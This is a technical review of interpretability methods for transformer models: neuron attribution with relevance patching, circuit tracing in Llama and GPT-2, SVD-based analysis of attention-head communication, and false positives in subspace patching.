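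*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) tested this idea in GPT-2 by projecting the residual stream onto several sets of directions and finding the single direction in each set that best detected a linguistic property. At one point in layer 5, the best MLP read direction detected whether a token had already appeared in the text with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 87 per cent for the best write direction and 62 per cent for the best coordinate of the stream. The comparison with coordinates is a little unfair, since an MLP in GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and a larger set is more likely to contain a good direction by chance. Comparing read and write directions is fairer because there are equal numbers of each. For some other properties, the read directions led by only a few points.

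### Relevance patching

The attribution method, relevance patching (RelP), adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain classifiers' decisions. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to whole layers and SAE features. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time and were the first to use it for individual MLP neurons and the connections between them.

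The method runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if several of its steps were simpler. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the gate σ inside each SiLU at their values on the current prompt. This leaves one nonlinear step, because a neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the stream. If x is the MLP's input, the neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) × g × u, where g = w₁ · x and u = w₂ · x

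Even with σ(g) frozen, this is a product of two quantities that both depend on x. RelP halves the gradient through every such product.

To see why, take y = pq with p = 3 and q = 4. The gradient of y with respect to p is 4, so multiplying it by p gives 12. Doing the same for q also gives 12. The two credits add up to 24, twice the value of y.

| Method | Credit for p | Credit for q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
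| Value × gradient | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| The same with the gradient halved | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, changing both together | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, changing one at a time | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Halving makes the credits add up to y. Without it, credit would double every time a path passed through a gated MLP, so a path through ten of them would receive 1,024 times too much. Neurons in early layers would have inflated scores because more MLPs follow them.

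However, the halved scores don't equal the effects of ablation. Setting either p or q to zero lowers y by 12, not 6. The halved scores are shares of an output, so researchers still need ablation to measure how much the output depends on each neuron.

When researchers have a pair of prompts that differ only in the property of interest, RelP gives a neuron the score

(a − a′) × gradient of m

where a is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the changed prompt, and m is the quantity to explain. Without a second prompt, a′ is zero. The guarantee that credits add up holds only in this second case, because the frozen quantities come from the original prompt and may differ on the changed one.

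Integrated gradients keep the nonlinearities and replace the single gradient with the average gradient between a′ and a. Arora and colleagues used the version from Marks and colleagues, which changes one neuron's activation at a time and holds the others fixed. The credits from this version don't have to add up (last row of the table). It also took ten backward passes, whereas RelP needs one.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient, on 100 pairs of sentences like the "Mary and John" example. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects of patching, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient's. GPT-2's MLPs don't multiply two readings, so this improvement must come from freezing the normalisation scales and the nonlinearities, not from halving. The gains were smaller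 for attention outputs.

RelP was not so far ahead when Arora and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are attention heads and whole MLPs. They describe it as the best method there, but its average error over five tasks in Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as for a method that uses the ordinary gradient. The best version of integrated gradients had an error of 0.10.

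### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

The main experiments used four grammar tasks from Marks and colleagues, in which the verb has to match its subject in number.

| Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each task, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, where the second prompt changed the subject's grammatical number. They treated the same neuron at two token positions as two units. They kept the units with the highest scores, set all the others to their averages in the original model, and measured the difference between the two verbs' logits on 40 new pairs.

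With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness (close to 1) and completeness (close to 0).

Scores varied less across output coordinates than across neurons, so researchers had to keep more coordinates to reach the same total score. The high-scoring coordinates were also heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

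RelP also worked when Arora and colleagues scored the neurons using only the original prompts, without pairs, as they would have to for behaviours with no obvious opposite. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients did. The results held when they set ablated activations to zero instead of the average. However, the prompts came from the same four templates, so this did not test RelP on ordinary text.

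Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They describe neurons in these models as approaching or competitive with SAE features, a weaker result than the one for Llama. Using a dictionary of about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference to the size of the SAE circuits.

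Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about neurons when they studied Pythia-70M on three of the same sentence types. About 100 SAE features explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. They followed the procedure of Marks and colleagues, so their "neurons" were probably output coordinates, which would explain much of the difference. Pythia-70M is also far smaller than Llama and has no gated MLPs. We would need to test both kinds of unit with the same method in both models to separate these explanations.

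The comparison with SAEs also depends on which SAEs researchers use. Those for Llama came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Better SAEs might give smaller circuits. But the researchers counted an SAE's whole reconstruction error as one unit, which makes SAE circuits look smaller than they are.

A circuit can be small even if its neurons are hard to interpret. In the task with "The secretaries near the cars", many neurons at the subject and the word after it, mostly in the middle layers, tracked whether the subject was plural. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in late layers and related to the form of the verb. But the highest-scoring neuron there activates positively on the English word "it"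 and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. It clearly contributes to the choice of verb, though "singular" is at best a partial description of what it responds to.

The circuits also leave out much of the mechanism. When the candidate units are MLP neurons, the attention layers keep running, so an attention head can still carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the sentence without appearing in the circuit. RelP's scores also exclude a neuron's influence on where that head attends, because RelP freezes the attention weights.

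The ablations would not necessarily reveal such an omission. The subject is always in the same position within a template, so the average activation at that position still contains whatever marks it as the subject. A neuron could thus score zero even though it helps an attention head find the subject, and replacing its activation with the average would not remove that help. Sentences with the subject in different positions would be a harder test.

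### Connections between the neurons

To draw a graph, researchers also need to know which neurons feed which. RelP scores a connection by tracing the later neuron's activation back to the earlier one, just as it traces a logit. Arora and colleagues then convert the result into a share of the later neuron's own score:

flow = (contribution to the later neuron ÷ its activation) × its score

Suppose a neuron has an activation of −4 and adds 3 to the answer's logit. If an earlier neuron contributes −2 to that activation, it supplies half of it, so the flow is half of 3, or 1.5. Dividing by the activation prevents the negative sign from making a helpful connection look harmful.

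This calculation can also include paths through the MLPs between two neurons, but counting only the direct path worked better. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each prompt, the researchers reached over 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 of them. That is around 100 incoming connections per neuron, so even a circuit with few neurons can have too many connections to read.

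The test is also weak evidence about any single connection. The researchers removed a neuron from the circuit once it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections, and their ablation replaced the activations of whole neurons. If connections affected the result only by determining which neurons stayed in the circuit, the test would miss a false connection between two neurons that both stayed.

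Kearney looked for connections between MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J using only their weights. He computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's write direction and every neuron's read direction. He expected the closest matches to be in the next few layers, but for most layers they were in the same layer. These can't be connections, because an MLP reads the residual stream before its neurons write to it.

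Many of the matches were between a neuron's own read and write directions. Kearney calls a neuron that writes against its read direction an erase neuron, and one that writes along it a preserve neuron. He examined several of them in one early layer. When he removed an erase neuron, the MLP's output along that neuron's read direction followed the incoming signal much more closely. When he removed a preserve neuron, that relationship disappeared or reversed. These results support his account of what the neurons do within one MLP, but he didn't measure whether removing them changed the models' predictions.

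Erase neurons can also make a large connection weight misleading. Like the opposing neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found, they can cancel part of an earlier neuron's signal before it reaches a later neuron. The weight between the earlier and later neurons does not reflect this cancellation, but a graph of direct connections shows it if the graph includes the erase neuron.

Llama's gated neurons make weight-based tracing harder still. Since each neuron multiplies two readings, it has no single read direction. With the gate frozen and the gradient halved, its read direction on a given prompt is

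½σ(g)(u w₁ + g w₂)

If w₁ is (1, 0) and w₂ is (0, 1), the read direction is (0.73, 0.37) for an input of (1, 2) and (0.44, 0.88) for an input of (2, 1). The connection weight from an earlier neuron therefore changes from prompt to prompt, even before we account for attention or normalisation. With Kearney's approach, we would have to compare each write direction with w₁ and w₂ separately, and neither comparison alone would determine the neuron's response.

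### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had studied the same kind of question with cross-layer transcoders. Their graphs suggested that the model they studied first identifies the state and then recalls its capital. To see whether tracing neurons would show similar steps, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about different cities.

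They traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that scored at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared at many positions in every data set they studied. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Their scores add up to more than the logit sum, because a neuron in a late layer and the earlier neurons that feed it both receive credit for the same effect.

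The choice of target affects which neurons appear. Suppose "Austin" and "Houston" both have logits among the top five. A neuron that raises the logit for "Austin" by 1 and lowers the logit for "Houston" by 1 gets a score of zero, although it helps the model choose between them. If the target were the difference between the two logits, as in the grammar tasks, the neuron's score would be 2. The cutoff also leaves out neurons with negative scores, which may suppress an answer.

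The researchers picked out the 23 of the 257 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions seemed most meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The intermediate step, "Texas", consists of two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21. Some of the labels are only approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

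To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's next word. This changed the most likely word for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state, which is good evidence that these neurons help specify which state's capital the model gives.

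The researchers measured the model's answer but didn't test each link in the chain, so we don't know from these results whether suppressing the "Dallas" neurons weakens the "Texas" neurons, as the graph implies. They also chose a separate multiplier for each group and don't report steering random groups of the same size. Multiplying an activation by −4 is a much larger change than ablating it, and might disturb the answer even if the neuron normally contributes little.

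The researchers ran a more systematic test on neuron 8079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group and whose description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by nine values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, some value in this range changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

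They interpret this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in its hidden layers. The neuron is important to the answer, but the result also fits other explanations. The neuron might promote capital cities in general, while other neurons determine which one is the answer. "Texas" may also become the top answer because it is strongly associated with Dallas, whether or not the model used it to reach "Austin".

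### Neurons for the last digit of a sum

Arora and colleagues also looked in Llama for neurons that correspond to the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how well each neuron's score separated sums with a given last digit from the rest. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and results near 0 or 1 mean almost perfect separation. For every digit, at least one neuron had a result above 0.9 or below 0.1. Neuron 11237 in layer 28 reached 0.998 for sums ending in 2.

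With so many neurons, a few might separate the sums well by chance. The researchers checked this by looking for neurons that track the remainder after dividing by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special relation to the decimal system, the results stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. They did find one neuron that distinguishes odd sums from even ones and another related to multiples of 5, but both properties depend only on the sum's last digit. These controls make coincidence unlikely. Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar neurons, so the new evidence concerns how much such neurons contribute to the answer.

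The automatic descriptions mostly missed this role. One neuron separated sums ending in 7 with a score of 0.990, but its description refers to years such as 1797 and 2017 in text about history and presidents. Descriptions are based on passages that strongly activate a neuron, and ordinary text contains many more dates than addition problems. A researcher who selected neurons by their descriptions, as in the Dallas example, could easily have missed this neuron.

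### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Even 257 neurons are too many to interpret one by one for every prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the work they had done by hand on the Dallas question. Their method computes how much each input token contributes to each neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each of the top logits, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects.

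The method measures each kind of similarity by cosine, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons both depend on "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their combined score is zero. The zero score is useful for steering because amplifying both neurons would cancel part of the effect.

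On the state capitals questions, the method almost never put neurons with completely opposite effects on the output in the same group. With 64 groups, this happened for 0.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 10.3 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups still weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which would be 1 for perfectly distinct groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.19. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups themselves.

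A language model then described each group, and a second step tested whether the description could predict the group's contributions. *ADAG* compares these descriptions with human ones for eight groups from the capitals task. For effects on the output, the average correlation was 0.81 for the model's descriptions and 0.65 for the human ones. For the influence of input tokens, the averages were 0.77 and 0.78. The method generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes only one. Its description of the inputs to the "say Austin" group had a correlation of only 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human description.

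## The subspaces through which attention heads read earlier layers

RelP and attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so they can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. To find out, other researchers look for the earlier components whose outputs led a head to attend from one token to another.

### A score for each pair of tokens

An attention head compares tokens using two weight matrices. The query matrix Q maps the vector of the current token, the destination, to a query. The key matrix K maps the vector of each token it could attend to, a source, to a key. The score for a pair is the dot product of the query and the key. If x is the destination's vector and y is the source's, then, leaving out the biases,

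score = (Qx) · (Ky) = x · (Ωy), where Ω = QᵀK

The head divides its scores by a constant and applies softmax, which turns the scores for each destination into positive attention weights that add up to 1.

The score is a product of two tokens' vectors, but it's linear in each of them separately. If we hold the source fixed, Ωy is the read direction for the destination, and we can split the score among the components that wrote x. But most earlier heads write at least a little along this direction, so a plain split gives a long list of heads, none of which contributes clearly more than the others.

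SVD can shorten the list. It breaks Ω into parts, each with a strength σₖ, a destination direction uₖ and a source direction vₖ, so that

score = σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

A part is large only if the destination has a sizeable component along uₖ and the source has one along vₖ. Let Ω be the matrix from the earlier SVD example, with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). For x = (3, 1) and y = (2, 1), the first part is 18 and the second is 1, so the score is 19. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so a score has at most 64 parts.

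*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024) applied this decomposition to image models and found that many of the paired directions had recognisable meanings. It also found that early layers attend more to similar tokens, while late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones.

### An inhibition signal between heads

Most of the work on language models uses the sentence about Mary and John, which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found duplicate-token heads that detect the repeated name, inhibition heads that pass this information to the last token, and name-mover heads that then attend to the other name and copy it.

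Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked in the weights for the signal that the inhibition heads send. They studied heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer first, both numbers counted from zero) and the name mover 9.9. They began with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which multiplies the writing head's value-output matrix by the reading head's Ω and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. The score was too noisy to use on whole heads, because pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

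The signal became clear when they used SVD to split the writing head's matrix into 64 components and scored each one separately. For one component with write direction w, of length 1, the score simplifies to

‖Ωᵀw‖ / ‖Ω‖

This score measures how strongly the reading head's matrix responds to w. Like a connection weight, it doesn't depend on the prompt. Component 2 of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average, and the other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two components. Merullo and colleagues found no similar low-dimensional channel for a third kind of connection, in which a previous-token head supplies an induction head's keys.

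To test the components, they measured how much more strongly head 9.9 attended to Mary than to the first John. Setting the highest-scoring component of one inhibition head to zero generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, although the effect was weak for head 7.3. These effects are modest, but each comes from removing one of 64 components in one of several heads that do the same job.

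A second experiment replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of one component's write direction. It used 200 prompts, and the right answer was the first name in half of them and the second name in the other half. For head 8.10, moving one way along the direction made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second. Other components and random heads didn't have this effect. The component therefore carries the position of the name to avoid, and the same value works whatever the names are.

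They also patched the inhibition directions between minimally different prompts. This removed 97.5 per cent of the difference between the two names' logits, but switched the model's answer in only 35 per cent of cases. These figures are compatible because removing the whole difference would only make the two logits equal.

### Finding the missing item in a list

If these components encode a position, they might also help the model choose among more than two items. Merullo and colleagues tested this with 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Each prompt mentions a list of objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing object.

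By adjusting one component, the researchers could direct head 9.9 to the first or last object but rarely to the ones between. With three components from heads 7.9 and 8.6, they could direct it to any object in a short list. They set the three components to every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 and recorded which object the head attended to most. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

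The researchers then set the components to values from the region for the right answer. Accuracy on lists of three rose from 64 to 86 per cent. On lists of eight it reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four.

The intervention uses the position of the right answer, which the model would normally have to compute. It is good evidence that later layers use these components to select an item, but weaker evidence for Merullo and colleagues' claim that long lists cause the model's usual errors by crowding the space. The model could also fail because earlier heads don't identify the missing object.

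*Talking Heads* relied heavily on what was already known about GPT-2 small. The researchers knew which heads interacted, and chose the components by hand.

### Choosing the parts for one prompt

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, automated the choice of directions. They split the reading head's Ω instead of the writing head's matrix, and choose the parts separately for each prompt and pair of tokens. (To include the biases, they add an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, to each token's vector.)

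The method first computes all 64 parts of the score. It then discards as noise the largest set of parts whose sum is zero or less, and keeps the rest. Suppose a head has only five parts, worth 6, 3, 2, −1.2 and −1, with a total of 8.8. The last three add up to −0.2, so the rule discards them. It can't also discard the 3, because the sum would then be 2.8. The remaining two parts add up to 9, slightly more than the whole score.

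The destination directions of the kept parts span one subspace, and their source directions span another. The researchers project each earlier head's output onto these subspaces. If o is the output an earlier head adds to the destination token, its contribution is

√σ₁(u₁ · o) + √σ₂(u₂ · o) + …

summed over the kept parts only. For an output added to the source token, vₖ replaces uₖ. They choose the signs of the directions so that positive values raise the score, and hold the normalisation scale at its value on the prompt.

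This formula can rank earlier heads wrongly because it leaves out how strongly the other token matches each part. Suppose the kept parts, 6 and 3, both have a singular value of 1.

| Part | Destination's component | Source's component | Product | Written into the destination by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Head P |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Head Q |

The formula gives P a contribution of 1 and Q a contribution of 3. But removing P's output would lower the score by 6, while removing Q's would lower it by only 3.

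To build a circuit, Franco and Crovella start from a name mover and keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70 per cent of the summed contributions. They then repeat the procedure for each of those heads. They trace a head only if it gives more than half of its attention to one source token. They ignore attention to the first token, which heads tend to attend to when they have nothing useful to copy.

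### Few parts, and often the same ones

On 256 IOI prompts, the rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 parts, and often just 2 or 3. It also kept few parts on 256 passages of ordinary text.

A small number alone doesn't show that the head relies on a few special directions, because the rule cancels positive parts against negative ones. If a head had 34 parts worth 1 and 30 parts worth −1, the rule would discard 60 of them and keep 4, although all 64 are the same size.

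The parts the rule kept provide stronger evidence. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used a single part. Inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used the same six or so parts. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a wide range, as we would expect from a head that has to compare whole tokens. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, their scores depended on a different but equally consistent set of parts.

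The selection also made tracing more accurate. With all 64 parts, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the connections Wang and colleagues had found didn't stand out. With only the selected parts, inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both, as did heads 7.3 and 7.9 for 9.9.

Across all 256 prompts, the most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that the trace could have reached. A random choice of 21 of the model's 144 heads would include two or three of those 16. However, the 11 presumably include the three name movers where the trace began, so the method itself found about eight. The other ten heads may be errors, or parts of the mechanism that the earlier study missed. Head 2.8, which appeared often in the full trace but is not in the earlier circuit, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and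 8.6.

### Changing one connection at a time

To test a connection, Franco and Crovella projected the earlier head's output onto the selected subspace. They subtracted this projection either at the earlier head, where the change can affect every later component, or only at the input of the head they were tracing. They also tried adding the projection a second time, and they measured the difference between the two names' logits.

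For almost every connection tested, removing it made the model worse at the task, and adding it again improved performance. Stronger connections generally had larger effects. The changes were very small. When a change was made only at the later head, that head's inputs before and after the change generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

The control used an equal number of directions, chosen at random from those the rule had discarded. It did not match the length of the vector removed, which may be shorter if earlier heads write less along the discarded directions.

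Name mover 9.6 was an exception. When the researchers removed some of its inputs, its attention score fell as predicted, but the model's answers improved. Self-repair or redundant paths might explain this. The trace can therefore be correct about attention and still predict the output poorly.

The trace is designed to cover only attention heads and only positive contributions. The negative contributions it discards can lower a score, and Franco and Crovella observed that these contributions help determine when a head does not attend to a token.

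### From the score to the attention weight

How much attention a token receives depends on its score relative to the other tokens' scores. If a part adds 6 to the score of every source token, the softmax weights don't change, even though the 2024 rule would rank that part highly.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore replaced the score with relative attention:

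relative attention = score of the chosen source − average score of the other sources

A part that raises every score equally contributes nothing to relative attention. Relative attention is linear, so Franco and Crovella can still divide it among the parts and the earlier components. They look for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of components writing into it, without which the head would not have attended to the token. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC) and used it to find, among other things, signals that make heads attend to the first token by default.

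The average treats all competing tokens alike, while the softmax depends mostly on the ones with high scores. Suppose that, after division by a constant, the chosen source has a score of 5 and two other tokens have scores of 4 and −10. The chosen source gets 73 per cent of the attention, and the third token gets almost none. If a part adds 2 to each of the first two scores, removing it hardly changes the weights, because the gap between those scores stays the same. Yet that part accounts for 1 of the total relative attention of 8.

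ACC++, the method in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026), uses the attention weight itself. It pairs every singular direction with every earlier component, including MLPs and the token embeddings, which gives more than 7,500 candidates for a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Removing a candidate while the other token stays fixed would lower a score by exactly that candidate's contribution, so ACC++ would rank P above Q in the earlier example.

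The researchers then use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight. They increase all the scores from zero to their actual values, starting from equal attention to every token. If pⱼ is the attention to source j at some point on this path and cⱼ is the candidate's contribution to that source's score, the candidate's credit for the chosen source s is the average over the path of

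pₛ(cₛ − c₁p₁ − c₂p₂ − …)

Subtracting the weighted sum makes a competing token count only in proportion to the attention it receives. In the three-token example, the part gets about 0.02 of the 0.40 that the chosen source gains over an equal share. Its credit isn't quite zero because the third token still gets some attention near the start of the path.

ACC++ removes candidates in order of credit until the attention weight falls below a threshold, which for IOI is 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens. With 20 tokens, the threshold is 0.125. The method does this separately for information in the destination and information in the sources. It doesn't recalculate the credits after each removal, so it can't guarantee the smallest possible set.

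| | Franco and Crovella's 2024 method | ACC (2025) | ACC++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later target | Score for one pair of tokens | Score minus the average of its competitors | Attention weight after the softmax |
| What it selects | Parts of Ω, then earlier heads | A subspace, then the components that write into it | Pairs of one direction and one component |
| When it stops | The discarded parts sum to zero or less | The selection supplies all the relative attention | Attention falls below a threshold |

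Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with ACC on IOI and two other tasks, choosing a later year and choosing a gendered pronoun. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and, at least for IOI and pronouns, Gemma-2 2B. Most of the signals ACC++ found used only one singular direction, and its circuits had fewer nodes and connections on average than ACC's. The two methods agreed with previously published circuits about equally well. In IOI, changing the selected signals affected the answers much more than changing random ones. ACC++ therefore gives a shorter explanation without any clear loss, but it hasn't been shown to find more of the true mechanism.

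The method can identify an MLP that wrote a signal but does not trace what caused the MLP to write it. Combining the method with RelP or transcoders might make it possible to trace that cause.

### Different circuits for the same task

Most circuit studies average over prompts, which can merge several mechanisms into one. Franco and colleagues looked for differences in mechanism across 3,000 IOI prompts, made from 15 sentence templates and both name orders.

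| Order | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" | Justin |
| BABA | "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" | Kelly |

Each prompt the model answered correctly has its own traced circuit, recorded as a list of connections, each paired with its singular direction. The distance between two circuits is the share of items found in either circuit that are not in both. For example, a circuit with items 1, 2 and 3 and a circuit with items 2, 3 and 4 share two of four items, so the distance between them is 0.5.

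In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped only weakly by name order or wording. The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared heads or connections without the singular directions. Many of the differences therefore concern what the heads read rather than which heads take part.

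Name mover 9.9 appears in the typical circuit for both name orders in GPT-2 small, but the signals it receives in the two orders have a negative cosine similarity. In the example with Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads write a signal into "Kelly" that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal into the last token, and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". In the example with Justin and Daniel, the answer is the first name, and the researchers describe the signals more vaguely, in terms of repetition and parallel structure.

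The mechanisms could still be partly the same despite the negative similarity. Merullo and colleagues had found one direction on which opposite signs refer to the first and second names, so reversing the names could reverse the signal without changing the channel. But the grouping must reflect more than a change of sign, because the researchers' list records which directions a circuit uses but not their signs.

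The descriptions should be read with caution. A language model wrote them from the passages that matched each signal most strongly. For the "second item" signal, these were mostly code and scientific notation, such as a variable ending in 2 after one ending in 1. That is a plausible analogue of Kelly's position in the sentence, but the passages contain no pairs of people. A second model scored each description by judging whether it fitted 20 strongly matching passages better than 20 random ones, but the matching passages came from the same 40 that the first model had used to write the description.

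A later version of the study extended the comparison to English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were also more alike. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of linguistic distance, but they were based on only six language pairs.

### What a choice made on one prompt says about the head

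These methods choose a new subspace for every prompt, but always from the same 64 pairs of directions, so a researcher can count how often a head uses each pair. If head 4.11 uses the same pair in almost every prompt, the researcher can reasonably say that the head detects previous tokens along those directions, at least in sentences like these.

Franco and Crovella took this approach with head 9.9, collecting the 12 source directions that the head used at least 100 times. They then measured how much of each token's vector lay in the subspace spanned by those directions. Names scored clearly higher than other words. But they chose and tested the subspace on the same 256 prompts, in which the names all occur in similar positions. For ordinary text, they reported how many directions the heads used but not whether these were the same directions.

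A causal test on the same prompt can also be weaker evidence than it seems. ACC++ removes signals until the head's attention falls below the threshold, so attention is guaranteed to fall. An effect on the model's answer is better evidence because it isn't guaranteed. A stronger test would fix a set of directions using one kind of sentence, then check whether they predict the head's attention in another. *Talking Heads* came closer to this by finding the inhibition components without running any prompts and then using some of them in two different tasks.

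The selection rule may also cause some of the variation between prompts. If a candidate just passes the threshold on one prompt and just misses it on the next, the two circuits differ even though the model has done almost the same thing. The threshold depends on the number of tokens, which varies between templates, so the rule may explain part of the grouping by wording in Pythia. It is less likely to explain the variation in GPT-2 small, since swapping two names doesn't usually change the length of a prompt.

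Even a direction that a head uses consistently may not match a single feature. Singular directions must be at right angles to one another, but the features a head reads might not be. If a head gives two pairs of features equal weight, SVD can return any of infinitely many mixtures of them. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) acknowledge that earlier studies, including their own, assumed a match without much justification. They argue that training aligns singular directions with features under some conditions, for at most as many features as the head has dimensions. In a real model, where the features are unknown, they treat an attention score made up of a few large terms as a sign of alignment.

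This sign is indirect, since a few large parts could each still mix several features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers a possible check. Its method contrasts covariances to look for features that queries and keys share, and it needs no sparse autoencoders, probes or further training. If this method and SVD found the same directions in a head, there would be less reason to suspect that the directions were artifacts of SVD.

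## When patching a subspace gives a false positive

To check whether a model uses a direction, researchers usually change the activations along it and see whether the output changes as expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even though it plays no part in the model's normal computation. False positives are most likely when researchers find the direction by searching for the one that changes the output most.

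### Learning a direction from its effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a search of this kind. Researchers start with a hypothesis about a variable the model computes. In the sentence about Mary and John, for example, the variable might be which position the repeated name had in the first clause. They pair a base prompt with a source prompt and work out how the model should complete the base prompt if this variable had its value from the source. If b and s are the activations on the two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

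b + ((s − b) · v)v

This replaces the base's component along v with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a form in which training maximises the average log-probability of the expected answer. The same procedure can learn several directions at once. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives the expected answer.

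DAS trains and scores a direction only by the effect of patching it, so neither step favors directions that the model uses without a patch.

### A patch that works through an unused unit

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second has a weight of 2 but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

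Suppose we patch from x to x′ along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projections of the two hidden vectors onto this direction differ by (x′ − x)/√2, so the patch changes each of the first two units by (x′ − x)/2. The second unit's output weight is 2, so the output changes by the full difference, x′ − x. The table shows the result for x = 1 and x′ = 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
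| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
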